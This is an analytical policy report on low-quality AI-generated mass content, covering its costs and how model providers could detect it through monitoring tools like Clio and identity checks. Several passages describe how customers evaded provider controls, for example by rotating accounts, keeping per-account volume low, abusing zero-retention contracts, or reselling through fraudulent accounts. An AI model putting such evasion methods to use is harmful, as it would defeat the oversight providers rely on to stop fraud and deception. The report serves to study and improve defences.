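In music, the gap between supply and listening is wider still. The French streaming service Deezer uses its own detector to look for AI-made tracks. In April 2026 it was receiving almost 75,000 a day, or 44% of all uploads, according to its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). By June it was receiving about 90,000 a day, and they made up more than half of uploads on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams.

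Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning someone inflated the play count to collect royalties. If the same share holds this year, real listening to AI tracks makes up only 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. The fraud is a serious problem, but all three positions already allow a provider to act against fraudsters.

The comparison exaggerates listeners' indifference, though. Uploads are all new, while streams include decades of older music, so new songs by people would also have a smaller share of streams than of uploads. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editors' playlists, and gives this as the reason why so few people hear them. Audiences could be larger on services that recommend AI tracks freely. (Deezer sells its detector to other companies, so it has an interest in publicising the problem.)

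Exposure to AI-generated content can be widespread even when each person encounters only a little of it. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, Deezer (2026) found that 74% of streaming users did not think they had any fully AI-generated music in their playlists. The company's own data suggest that 57% do, though a single track is presumably enough to count. In a test the year before, 97% of people could not tell two AI songs from a human one. "Low quality" is therefore often the wrong complaint about AI music. People object to not being told that music is AI-generated, and 80% want it labeled.

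Musicians could lose money even if listeners don't mind. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and others pay pro rata, so an artist's income depends on their share of all streams. If the total pot is fixed and AI tracks get 0.45% of streams, a musician who would have earned $1,000 loses $4.50. On a service that also paid for the fraudulent streams, a 3% share would cost the same musician $30. A study for CISAC, an international body representing songwriters' royalty societies, forecast that AI would put nearly 25% of creators' income at risk by 2028. For streaming royalties alone to account for that, AI music would need a far larger audience than Deezer has measured.

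### Spam as a yardstick

Email spam is the best-known example of a business that does far more harm than it earns. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or about $100 of harm for every dollar earned. In an earlier version of the paper, Reiley and Rao (2012) calculated that this ratio was three times that of car theft and at least 100 times that of pollution from cars.

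Rao told the radio programme Marketplace, in Wood's *The surprising economics of spam* (2012), that people waste time deleting spam and lose real messages to their filters. Companies also pay for the filtering, without which the total cost of spam would have been much higher.

Rao and Reiley's ratio of spam's costs to spammers' revenue is rough. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), a post by an economist who had discussed their paper at a conference, puts the revenue at about $300 million, which would make the ratio 67 to 1. But Rao and Reiley compared American costs with worldwide revenue, so the global ratio must be higher than theirs.

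Spam does so much harm for so little gain because senders pay almost nothing to send it, recipients never asked for it, and hardly any of them buy anything. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) puts the volume at about 100 billion messages a day. At that volume, spammers earned around $5.50 per million messages.

A podcast earns nothing until someone plays it, and Inception Point earned about five cents per listener, according to its early figures. Suppose a disappointed listener wastes two minutes and their time is worth $15 an hour, so they lose 50 cents. If every listener were disappointed, the ratio of harm to earnings would be 10 to 1, a tenth of Rao and Reiley's figure for spam. If only one in ten were disappointed, the harm would equal the earnings, and the other nine would have got something they wanted.

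The same reasoning applies to the travel guides, which this report has assumed do $5 of harm each. At $15 an hour, $5 is the value of 20 minutes. A guide that nobody buys would do that much harm if 1,200 shoppers each spent a second scrolling past it. That many shoppers might well scroll past a guide to a popular city, but probably not past one to a small town, far down the search results. If even one buyer lost an afternoon because of a guide, the harm would be well above $5.

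Even spam isn't always unwanted. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) treat commercial spam that is neither deceptive nor malicious as a form of advertising, and argue that a fair number of people want to receive it. Still, most of Rao and Reiley's ratio comes from sending people messages they didn't ask for, so it applies poorly to content that people choose to open.

It applies better to content that a recommendation system chooses for people. Weedon and colleagues cite a February 2026 New York Times investigation that examined more than 1,000 short YouTube videos recommended to young children and found that the algorithm was heavily promoting AI-made videos aimed at toddlers. Google Discover showed some of the invented stories from the French fake news sites to millions of people who had not searched for them, and such sites can earn their owners thousands of euros a day. The news sites are deceptive,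 so a conduct rule would cover them. The toddlers' videos are stronger evidence for policing quality, because their audience is large and did not choose them. But valuing attention at $15 an hour does not work for two-year-olds, and the possible effects on their development remain uncertain.

### Editors and other gatekeepers

Some people, such as magazine editors, have to deal with every item they receive, even if it never reaches an audience. *Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine open to all writers, stopped taking submissions on 20 February 2023 because so many were machine-written. Its editor, Neil Clarke, said he had banned about 100 people in January and more than 500 in the first 20 days of February. If each of those 500 cases took five minutes, they took more than a full working week in total. While submissions were closed, honest writers could not send in stories either.

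The magazine's readers saw none of these stories, so a study of what readers saw would have found no harm. The burden also came from the senders' conduct, so a provider could act on it without judging the quality of the writing.

A large platform can automate detection, but it will then wrongly flag some honest producers, as spam filters do with legitimate email. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that the company has detected more than 42 million AI tracks since it launched its tool. Deezer says it wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made tracks. If Deezer receives as many human-made tracks as AI tracks, that could still mean up to nine mistakes a day, or over 3,000 a year.

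### Who benefits

Buyers get lower prices. The AI books in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample cost $7.93 on average, compared with $16.53 for the others. Some producers also earn a good living. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, eight substantially AI-written books under the most successful author name brought in $1.7 million in a year, before Amazon's share. Eight books is hardly mass production, though, and publishing in volume looks less rewarding. One romance writer, known as Coral Hart, reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, fewer than 250 per title.

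Small sums matter more in poorer countries. According to Weedon and colleagues, YouTube reportedly pays about $1 per 1,000 views in Pakistan and $5 to $7 in the United States, so a producer in Pakistan who attracts American viewers can earn several times the local rate. Some of the people a provider would cut off have few comparable ways to make money.

AI also gives writers cheap translation and editing, which helps those who don't work in English. But more content in a language doesn't always help its speakers. The journalist who uncovered the French fake news sites found far more of them than similar sites in English (over 300) or German (over 150).

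Audiences enjoy some of this material. Weedon and colleagues point to research on pictures such as "Spider Jesus", which many viewers took as a joke and liked. Songs by Eddie Dalton, an AI-generated singer, topped the iTunes charts in April 2026. But Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-made video, peaked at around a million users, then fell below 500,000 while costing about $1 million a day. One failed app is weak evidence, but it suggests that people tolerate AI videos in a mixed feed more readily than they seek them out.

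### What gets pushed aside

Weedon and colleagues list displacement among the main open questions. A mass-produced video in a feed or search result takes the place of something else, and outsiders rarely know what. A bland podcast about whales harms hardly anyone if it fills a gap, but if it displaces a marine biologist's show, listeners miss a better programme and the biologist loses an audience.

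Individual creators report large losses. The French Whisperer, who makes history recordings for YouTube, saw views fall by roughly 60% in a year and blames AI-made competitors. A video from one of these competitors had 2.3 million views. The timing fits that explanation, but YouTube may have changed its recommendations, or viewers may have moved on.

Chakrabarty and colleagues provide more direct evidence for novels. In their sample, books without AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places in the genres and months with the fewest AI releases, and about 63% where AI releases were most common. But any book that enters a top 25 list displaces another, and readers may have preferred the newcomer.

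Studies of images have found that AI reduces how much human artists produce as well as how much they sell. Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that AI crowded out the production of other images in an online marketplace, while the quality and variety of the images on sale rose. Research on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, also found that established artists produced less after image generators arrived. Buyers of stock images may therefore be better off even as illustrators leave the market. The evidence from books, where authors have kept writing, may not apply elsewhere.

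To measure displacement in feeds, researchers would need to know how platforms rank content and what people would have seen without the AI material. Platforms don't share that information. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let outsiders study public posts on Facebook. Weedon and colleagues say that researchers also lack baselines for slower effects, such as declining trust and lost work for translators and editors.

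One of these unmeasured harms would fall on the providers. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues found that training models indiscriminately on model-generated text causes lasting defects, because the rarer kinds of material disappear. Nobody yet knows how much this has affected models in use. If customers fill the web with unread travel guides, providers may have to pay to filter them out of their next training set.

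## Whether a provider can recognise it from usage

A provider that wanted to reduce these harms would first have to find the customers who cause them. It could judge the quality of their output, or look at how much they produce, how often and through how many accounts. Either way, it would need to distinguish a publisher that releases 500 travel guides without reading them from a tourist board that corrects every page.

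### Measuring slop

For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 people who work in fields such as journalism, linguistics and language technology what makes a text slop. They sorted the answers into seven faults: too little information for the text's length, straying from the subject, factual errors, bias, repetition, incoherence and the wrong tone.

Shaib and colleagues then hired five professional copy-editors for a trial and kept three for the main study. The editors read news articles and short answers to search queries, said whether each was slop, and then marked the faulty passages.

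They often marked the same passages. Depending on the pair, 64% to 80% of one editor's marks overlapped with the other's. But they could not agree on which texts were slop. A common measure of such agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. On average, the editors called 36% of articles slop. Two people who applied the label at random at that rate would agree 54% of the time and have a kappa of zero. The three pairs of editors had kappas of 0.11, 0.01 and −0.12. Another statistic, which is more reliable when one answer is less common than the other, was still low, at 0.07 to 0.21. So the editors noticed many of the same faults but disagreed about when a text had enough of them to be slop.

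Software did no better. The best statistical tool, which used only sentence structure, ranked a slop text above an acceptable one 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Shaib and colleagues also gave the editors' instructions to three language models. GPT-5 labelled only 8% of texts as slop, and the editors agreed with 38% of those labels. Since the editors called about a third of all texts slop, GPT-5 did little better than picking texts at random. Newer models may follow the instructions more closely, but no model can agree with all three editors when they disagree with one another.

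Human review is also expensive. An editor took 10 to 15 minutes to review an article, at $35 to $45 an hour, so each review cost roughly $6 to $11. By comparison, Inception Point spent about $1 to make a podcast episode.

Later researchers have mostly measured something narrower. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) tested 18 models on 112 everyday writing tasks, such as declining a discount, and scored almost 20,000 results for excess length, repeated openings, evenly sized paragraphs and stock phrases. Mistral Large nearly always came out worst, but the order of the other models changed with the weight given to each score. Neither an AI detector nor votes from website visitors confirmed the order. A provider that ranked its customers this way would probably have the same problems. The four scores also don't measure accuracy, so they would not show that a restaurant in a travel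 guide had closed.

*Science or Slop?* (2026) had more success with research papers. It measures patterns across a whole paper, such as references from one section to another, and papers that scored as more AI-like tended to get lower marks from human reviewers. But research papers have a fairly fixed form, and reviewers broadly know what a good one should contain, so it would be much harder to do the same for podcasts about whales.

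Detecting AI text is easier than judging its quality. Madler (2026), in *SlopShape*, identified AI-written company blog posts from their structure alone, scoring 97 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure. That could help a bookshop or a search engine, but a model provider already knows its own model wrote the text.

### Signals from the pattern of use

Madler notes that YouTube looks at coordinated accounts and the pace of uploads instead of wording. A model provider could use similar rate-based signals, which come from the volume, speed or pattern of use rather than from any single output. These signals don't require anyone to judge the quality of the output, but each one also appears in the usage of some legitimate businesses.

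The simplest signal is request volume. A customer who generates 500 guides in an afternoon stands out from a shopkeeper who drafts three emails, but so does a retailer with 50,000 product descriptions. Some mass producers are also small customers. At 150 words a minute, Inception Point's 3,000 weekly episodes of 11 minutes come to about 5 million words, or 700,000 a day, while the average GPT-3 application produced 15 million a day in 2021. Drafts and fact-checking would have increased Inception Point's total, but a limit low enough to catch it would also have caught many ordinary applications.

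A second signal is near-identical prompts. A mass producer often writes one instruction and changes a few words each time, such as the name of the town. An estate agent with 2,000 flats to describe would do the same. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency, LKM Company, that used Claude to run about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles. Its prompts all specified the same data format, exact character limits and three or four links per article. A programmer working for the estate agent might write much the same prompt. Unlike the estate agent's listings, the agency's articles carried the names of invented journalists, and some rewrote one story with opposite political slants for different audiences. A provider could learn that only from the text or the websites.

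Linked accounts are better evidence, because few honest customers need dozens of accounts. One operator in Bangladesh, also described by Anthropic, rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. But a marketing agency might keep a separate account for each client and pay for them all with one card. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies people who copy a model by collecting its answers. It observes that access keys (the passwords that customers' software uses) tend to take turns when the same group of machines runs them. Honest companies also spread work over several keys so that one failure doesn't stop everything, and their keys might take turns too. Providers don't publish how they detect coordinated accounts, so outsiders can't check how often the detectors are wrong.

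Regular timing suggests that a customer has automated the work. The Bangladeshi operator's software produced fixed batches of 15 headlines and three detailed stories, but a weather service that rewrites its forecast every hour, day and night, would look just as automated.

Automatic posting would be the most informative signal for a provider, since it means that nobody reads the text before the public does, but it is also the hardest to see. The provider usually sends text back to the customer without learning where it goes next. It may see the posting if its model operates the website directly, or if the customer asks the model to write the posting software. Even then, a railway that automatically publishes delay notices because passengers need them quickly would look the same. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives a similar example.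 A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm to defraud advertisers.

A provider can combine these signals. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) reports that a system combining several streams of data over different time scales found abuse of a security product ten times more effectively than fixed rules. The system relied partly on experts to rank what looked suspicious, and experts judging lawful mass production would first have to agree on what to look for. Email services can also count complaints from recipients, but readers of a bad travel guide don't know which model wrote it and have no reason to complain to the model's provider.

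### How Clio works, and what it found

Anthropic's monitoring tool, Clio, groups conversations by meaning (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). If 40 accounts each asked Claude for search keywords about garden sheds, Clio could group those conversations together even if the requests were worded differently.

Clio extracts features from each conversation, such as its language, its length and a short statement of its topic. It then converts each topic into numbers, giving similar topics similar numbers, and groups the conversations whose numbers are close. The 40 requests about sheds would probably end up together even if no two shared a sentence. Next, a model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and description. Clio sorts the groups into broader categories so that an analyst can browse thousands of them. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, authorised staff review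 any group that looks suspicious.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider could easily afford to run it often.

In 2024 Clio revealed a real group much like the one about sheds, in which many accounts on the free version of Claude were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and coordinated to produce search spam, and removed them.

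Anthropic acted here because the accounts were coordinated, as the third position would recommend. It gave the same reason for removing a network of accounts that generated sexual role-play. That content was against the rules, but Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation. If one openly named company had requested all the search keywords from a single paid account, Clio might have found the same pattern, but staff would have had no coordinated accounts to remove.

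Clio looks for patterns across many users. To examine a single customer's use, Anthropic has a second method, which Sumers and colleagues described in February 2025. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises those summaries in a report on the customer's overall activity. Staff can check the report against the interactions it cites. Such a report could show that a customer had ordered 500 travel guides. Anthropic first used the method to monitor how people operated computers with Claude. The most harmful behaviour it found, excluding that of known testers, was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

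Providers have since reported larger operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ban on accounts linked to Rybar, a content farm of Russian origin. Anthropic banned the agency LKM Company before its fake news sites had built a real audience. Anthropic found the agency during a wider investigation of influence operations, so volume alone doesn't seem to have led to its detection. In another case, a tip from an outside group prompted the investigation of a propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic.

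None of the influence operations or scams in Anthropic's 2026 report involved content that was honest but dull. However, Anthropic chooses notable cases to write about, so it may have dealt with customers who produced such content and not reported it.

One of the cases would have been very hard to recognise from the conversations alone. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised their members as human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app. According to Anthropic, the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange", so a reviewer had to know what the studio had promised its users.

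### AkiraBot and the limits on length

A spam operation called AkiraBot shows how much a provider can miss. It used an OpenAI model to write messages promoting dubious search-ranking services to small and medium-sized businesses. It targeted over 400,000 websites, according to National Law Review's *AI Powered Bot Targeted 400,000 Websites* (2025), and reached more than 80,000 in four months, according to TechSpot. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne publicised the operation in April 2025, and OpenAI disabled its access.

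Every version of AkiraBot apparently used one of two OpenAI keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered AkiraBot Evades CAPTCHA to Spam 80,000 Websites*, so its traffic was not scattered over hundreds of accounts. OpenAI already had a rule against spam, but it is unclear whether the company had noticed anything before SentinelOne did.

The operation's small size may help explain why it lasted. Eighty thousand messages in four months is about one every two minutes. At 100 words each, that is about 67,000 words a day, less than half a percent of what the average GPT-3 application produced in 2021. The bot must have written some messages that never arrived, but even with five times as many it would have been a small customer. It was recognisable because every message was an unrequested sales pitch to a stranger, and a provider would have had to look at the messages to notice that.

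A cap on the length of each output would not have helped, because the messages were short. A pilot study showed that OpenAI's earlier caps on GPT-3 had done little to reduce violations. The company had expected long texts to be the main danger, because earlier influence campaigns had used long misleading articles written by hand. By 2022 it thought short posts drawing attention to misleading material could be a greater risk. The travel-guide publisher could also get round a cap by requesting one chapter at a time. Rate limits had the side benefit of helping customers control their spending.

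### When most flags are wrong

When mass producers are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose 5,000 of a provider's 1,000,000 business accounts (0.5%) belong to mass producers, and its detector catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the other accounts. It would flag 4,500 mass producers and 19,900 other customers, so only about 18% of its flags would be right.

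The general formula is

share of flags that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of customers who are mass producers, d is the share of them that the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate, the share of other customers it wrongly flags.

Catching more mass producers would hardly make the detector's flags more reliable. Even if it found all 5,000, only 20% of its flags would be right, because other customers outnumber mass producers by 199 to 1. Reducing the false positive rate helps much more. At a rate of 0.45%, half the flags would be right, and at 0.05%, nine in ten would be. The share of correct flags also depends on how common mass producers are, which is unknown. If they made up 5% of accounts, 70% of the original detector's flags would be right.

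Whether a provider could tolerate 19,900 mistakes depends on what it does when it flags an account. If it sends a question that takes ten minutes to answer, the wrongly flagged customers lose about 3,300 hours between them. If it suspends every flagged account, it interrupts the work of 19,900 businesses to stop 4,500 mass producers, some of whom will open new accounts.

The provider could have staff check each flag first. At half an hour each, 24,400 flags would take 12,200 hours, or about a year's work for seven people. If the staff cleared 95% of the wrongly flagged customers and confirmed 90% of the mass producers, 995 wrong flags and 4,050 correct ones would remain, so about 80% of the remaining flags would be correct. Reviewers might be this accurate on a factual question, such as whether 40 accounts belong to one operator. But Shaib and colleagues' three editors could not agree on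 which texts were slop, so reviewers who had to judge quality would probably do much worse.

Some mistakes are also hard to foresee. When Anthropic used Clio to check its other detectors, it found that they had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics. Anthropic does not ban anyone automatically based on Clio's groups alone, partly because a group can include customers who have done nothing wrong.

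Anthropic also publishes figures on its bans and appeals, but doesn't break them down by type of violation. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). About 11% of appeals succeeded, compared with 3% in the previous half-year, when Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals.

The 42,000 reversals are only 0.4% of the bans, but most banned users never appealed, and some of them may have been innocent. The true number of mistakes could be almost anywhere between 42,000 and about 1.2 million, which is the total if 11% of all the bans were wrong. It is probably far below 1.2 million, since people who believe they are innocent are more likely to appeal, and many of the banned accounts were presumably fakes that their owners replaced instead of appealing.

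### Privacy, and the customers a provider cannot see

A provider can count and time requests without learning much about a customer's business. To find out whether a customer attributes articles to invented reporters or sends unwanted sales pitches, a person or program has to read the prompts, which may contain unpublished books, client lists or product plans. The less a provider reads, the more it has to rely on signals that honest businesses also produce.

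Anthropic applies fewer privacy protections when it uses Clio for enforcement than for general research. For research, it tells the model to leave out private details, discards groups of conversations that come from too few accounts, and has a model remove any description that still contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final descriptions. For enforcement, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final check because it needs to know whose accounts to close. A small number of authorised staff can then trace the results to individual accounts and read flagged conversations.

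In the example of a million accounts, human reviewers would read some of the work of 19,900 businesses that were not mass producers. Customers may accept this as part of a search for fraud, but they would have more reason to object if the provider were reading their drafts to judge their quality.

Some customers, which might include hospitals and law firms, have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with these contracts from Clio. It can presumably still see how much they use, since it has to bill them, but it has no stored text to search for 500 similar requests. Such contracts can also attract people with something to hide. Anthropic's 2026 report mentions abuse of zero retention among the ways that state-linked researchers got round its controls.

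Providers can see even less when usage comes through a reseller. When a company builds a writing tool on someone else's model, the provider may see only that company's account, with thousands of users' requests mixed together. The subscriber who generated 83,000 reviews for moving companies showed up in Rytr's own records, but a provider supplying a tool like Rytr's might have seen only a single account with heavy use.

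Some resellers also hide themselves. Anthropic found that the Chinese AI company Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. Moonshot didn't tell these customers, who thought they were using its own model. The requests came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, each sending fewer than six a day on average, which is less than many people type by hand.

If the publisher of the travel guides had been one of Moonshot's customers, its 500 requests could have reached Anthropic through 500 different accounts. Clio might still have grouped them by subject, but it could not have shown that they all came from one publisher. Identity checks on the account holders would not have revealed the publisher either, because it had no account with Anthropic.

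## What know-your-customer checks would add

Usage data can show a provider what an account does, but not who runs it or what business they are in. A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies who a customer is, and sometimes what they do, before or during service. Banks have to find out both. KYC checks would have made Moonshot's 5,380 fraudulent accounts much harder to open, but the publisher of the 500 unread travel guides would probably have passed them.

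### What a bank has to find out

FinCEN, the US Treasury's bureau for financial crime, requires banks to verify a customer's identity, identify the people behind a company, understand what the account is for, and keep monitoring it for suspicious transactions, according to its *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*.

For a company, the bank needs the names of anyone who owns at least 25% of it and of one person who runs it, according to FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026). Indirect ownership counts, so if someone owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of the customer, their share is 30% and the customer must name them. The bank can generally accept what the customer tells it about ownership unless it has reason to doubt it, so customers have some room to lie.

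Knowing an account's purpose gives the bank a baseline for later monitoring. If a café told its bank to expect daily deposits and then starts wiring large sums abroad, the bank will ask questions. The bank needs no explanation when the purpose is obvious, as with a safe deposit box.

A model provider could use identity and ownership checks mainly against evasion. Anthropic bars banned customers from returning through a new account or somebody else's, but it can enforce that only if it recognises them. If each identity document could open only one account, the Bangladeshi operator with 29 Claude accounts would have needed documents from 29 people. Ownership records could also connect 40 local news sites that one person runs through separate companies. But a shared owner by itself proves little about whether businesses operate together. When banks add up cash transactions for reporting, FinCEN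 tells them to presume that businesses with the same owner operate independently unless there are signs that they don't, such as the same staff at the same address.

Neither check shows what a customer makes. LKM Company, which ran about 70 fake news sites, was an advertising agency, and Inception Point had a chief executive who gave interviews, so both could presumably have produced valid documents.

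To learn what a customer makes, a provider has to ask about its purpose and then monitor its usage. A customer who lies gives the provider grounds to act, but the publisher of the travel guides might admit that nobody will read them before they go on sale. Its usage would then match its stated purpose, and monitoring would flag nothing. Banks monitor customers for signs of crime, but a provider has no comparable test for dull guides. The provider would know more about the publisher but would still have to choose among the three positions.

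Stated purposes could at least reduce false alarms. In the earlier example of a million accounts, about 18% of the detector's flags were right. Suppose the stated purpose explains the heavy use of 15,000 of the 19,900 wrongly flagged customers, but 1,000 of the 4,500 flagged mass producers also clear themselves with a plausible explanation. That leaves 8,400 flags, of which 3,500, or 42%, are right. The provider would no longer need to look more closely at most of the wrongly flagged customers, but it would miss some mass producers that the detector had caught.

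### Proposals aimed at security threats

The main proposals for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI have had targets other than low-quality mass production. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to check the customers who train the most advanced models. They were worried about biological weapons, cyberattacks and the Chinese military's access to American chips.

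Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only above a threshold, which they suggested setting at roughly the computing power used to train GPT-4. That training run cost an estimated $50 million. Inception Point, spending no more than $3,000 a week, would have needed about 320 years to spend that much. The scheme also left out inference, the running of a finished model, which is the only computing a podcast company pays for.

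Parts of their analysis still apply to model providers. They would have cloud companies ask customers what the computing power is for, then watch for use that doesn't fit. But they admit that a stated purpose is hard to verify, partly because some cloud services are designed so that the cloud company cannot see the customer's data. A model provider can check more easily because prompts pass through its own systems, although a zero-retention contract removes much of that advantage.

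Egan and Heim also expect customers to split large projects to stay below the threshold. Bank customers split their cash transactions when banks had to report those above $10,000, and the practice, called structuring, is now a crime. The travel-guide publisher could order 100 guides from each of five providers. Cloud companies could catch splitting by sharing information, but American competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other.

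The banks' record suggests that know-your-customer checks need enforcement. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules and few banks complied, according to Egan and Heim. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 produced a sharp rise in reports, but also more evasion by customers. Model providers charge by volume, so they have a similar reason to be lax about a check that nobody enforces.

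In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed know-your-customer checks for cloud services. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, though not their American ones, and to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security listed fraud, theft and terrorism among the risks that such checks address. Some commenters on an earlier notice thought malicious users were savvy enough to avoid verification.

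AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* summarised a proposed version of the rule in March 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have finalised it since.

Commerce took a different route in November 2026. Until then, export controls let data centres give Chinese companies remote use of chips that needed a licence to be shipped to China, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or certain other countries, or have a parent company there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip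 capacity. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Data centres will therefore have to check who owns their customers. The purpose is to stop companies from getting round existing limits on sensitive technology, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A Chinese publisher renting a few chips to write low-quality travel guides would fall far below the threshold.

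### What model providers check now

OpenAI began checking some business customers in April 2025. Gülen's *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (2025) reported that organisations would need verification to use certain future models, and that the stated aim was safe use of advanced AI. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that each identity document could verify only one organisation.

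The current procedure is closer to a bank's. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to supply its legal name, address, registration number and accurate information about its activities or "intended use of OpenAI". OpenAI may compare these details with official records. It may also ask an individual for a physical identity document and a selfie. The instructions mention proof that the applicant can act for the business, but no check on who owns it.

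The check could help OpenAI link accounts, but it controls access to particular products and models, not how much a customer may generate. A business that fails the check can keep using whatever it already had. Failing therefore matters little to someone who wants bland prose about restaurants, because an older model can write it well.

Anthropic's verification programmes for looser safeguards also have little to do with volume. Its other main check is on location and ownership. In September 2025 it barred businesses more than half owned by firms from regions it does not serve, such as China. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that a policy update in November 2026 clarified which people and businesses the regional restrictions cover.

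Since January 2023, China's rules on "deep synthesis", which covers software that generates text, pictures, sound or video, have required providers to verify users' real identities before letting them publish through the service. A phone number can be enough. The requirement lets the state trace a post to a person, but it doesn't address the post's quality.

OpenAI's newest check, on resale, has applied since 20 November 2026. It requires any service that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models to get the company's review and approval first. This includes gateways and routers, which pass each customer's request to a suitable model. The Chinese business news site Jiemian (界面新闻) reports in *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026) that approved partners must also match OpenAI's safeguards and investigate violations.

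The rule leaves part of the policing to the reseller, which can tell its customers apart, but it has two large gaps. An application doesn't need approval just for using an OpenAI model in its own features, so a writing tool like Rytr could still have a subscriber who generates 83,000 reviews. And a reseller that hides what it is doing, as Moonshot did with Claude, is unlikely to apply for approval.

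Banks have a similar gap. FinCEN does not automatically require a bank to identify its customers' customers, even when the customer is another financial institution. The bank decides how much to ask based on the risk.

### Registering to send texts in bulk

American phone companies run the closest existing scheme for lawful bulk senders, known in the industry as 10DLC (short for "ten-digit long code"). It applies to texts that businesses send by software from ordinary ten-digit numbers, and it covers customers who send through resellers. Messaging companies such as Twilio began blocking unregistered texts in 2023. No statute created the scheme, but the Federal Communications Commission had classified texting as an "information service" in 2018, which left phone companies free to block messages.

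A business first registers its brand by giving its legal name, tax number, address and website to The Campaign Registry, a private company that runs the database and checks the details against official records. The business then registers each campaign, a particular use of texting such as appointment reminders or sales offers. It supplies sample messages and explains how recipients agreed to be texted. Reviewers can reject a campaign if, for example, the website has no form where people could have signed up.

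Under the scheme, a dentist who sends reminders through a booking app also has to register, or the app has to register for them. If a model provider adopted this rule, a company building a writing tool would have to declare each large publisher that used the tool. The provider could then recognise when requests arriving through several tools came from the same publisher.

In 2025, registering a brand cost about $4.50, and fuller vetting cost about $40 more. A campaign review cost about $15, followed by a monthly fee of $1.50 to $10. The first year came to between $37 and $180, before markups and the charge for each text. Spread over 500 travel guides, even $180 is 36 cents a guide, well below the $2 profit on each small-town guide. Fees on this scale would not change what the publisher produced.

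Registration also determines how much a business may send. T-Mobile has allowed the smallest registered businesses to send about 2,000 message segments a day, and those with the highest trust scores 200,000. At 2,000 a day, the loan broker would need 25 days to text 50,000 T-Mobile customers, which would give people time to complain before most of the messages went out. A model provider could similarly give a new account a low limit on bulk work and raise it as the customer builds a clean record.

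The scheme mostly regulates conduct. Reviewers ask who the sender is and whether recipients agreed to get the texts, but not whether the texts are well written. The consent question is hard to apply to books or podcasts, because nobody signs up in advance to see a travel guide in a search result.

Phone companies also use registration to refuse whole lines of lawful business. They bar texts about payday loans and most loans from brokers, and texts selling cannabis even in states that permit it. The loan broker could not register even to send an honest offer to people who had asked for one. A model provider that learned its customers' purposes might likewise start refusing lawful uses it found embarrassing.

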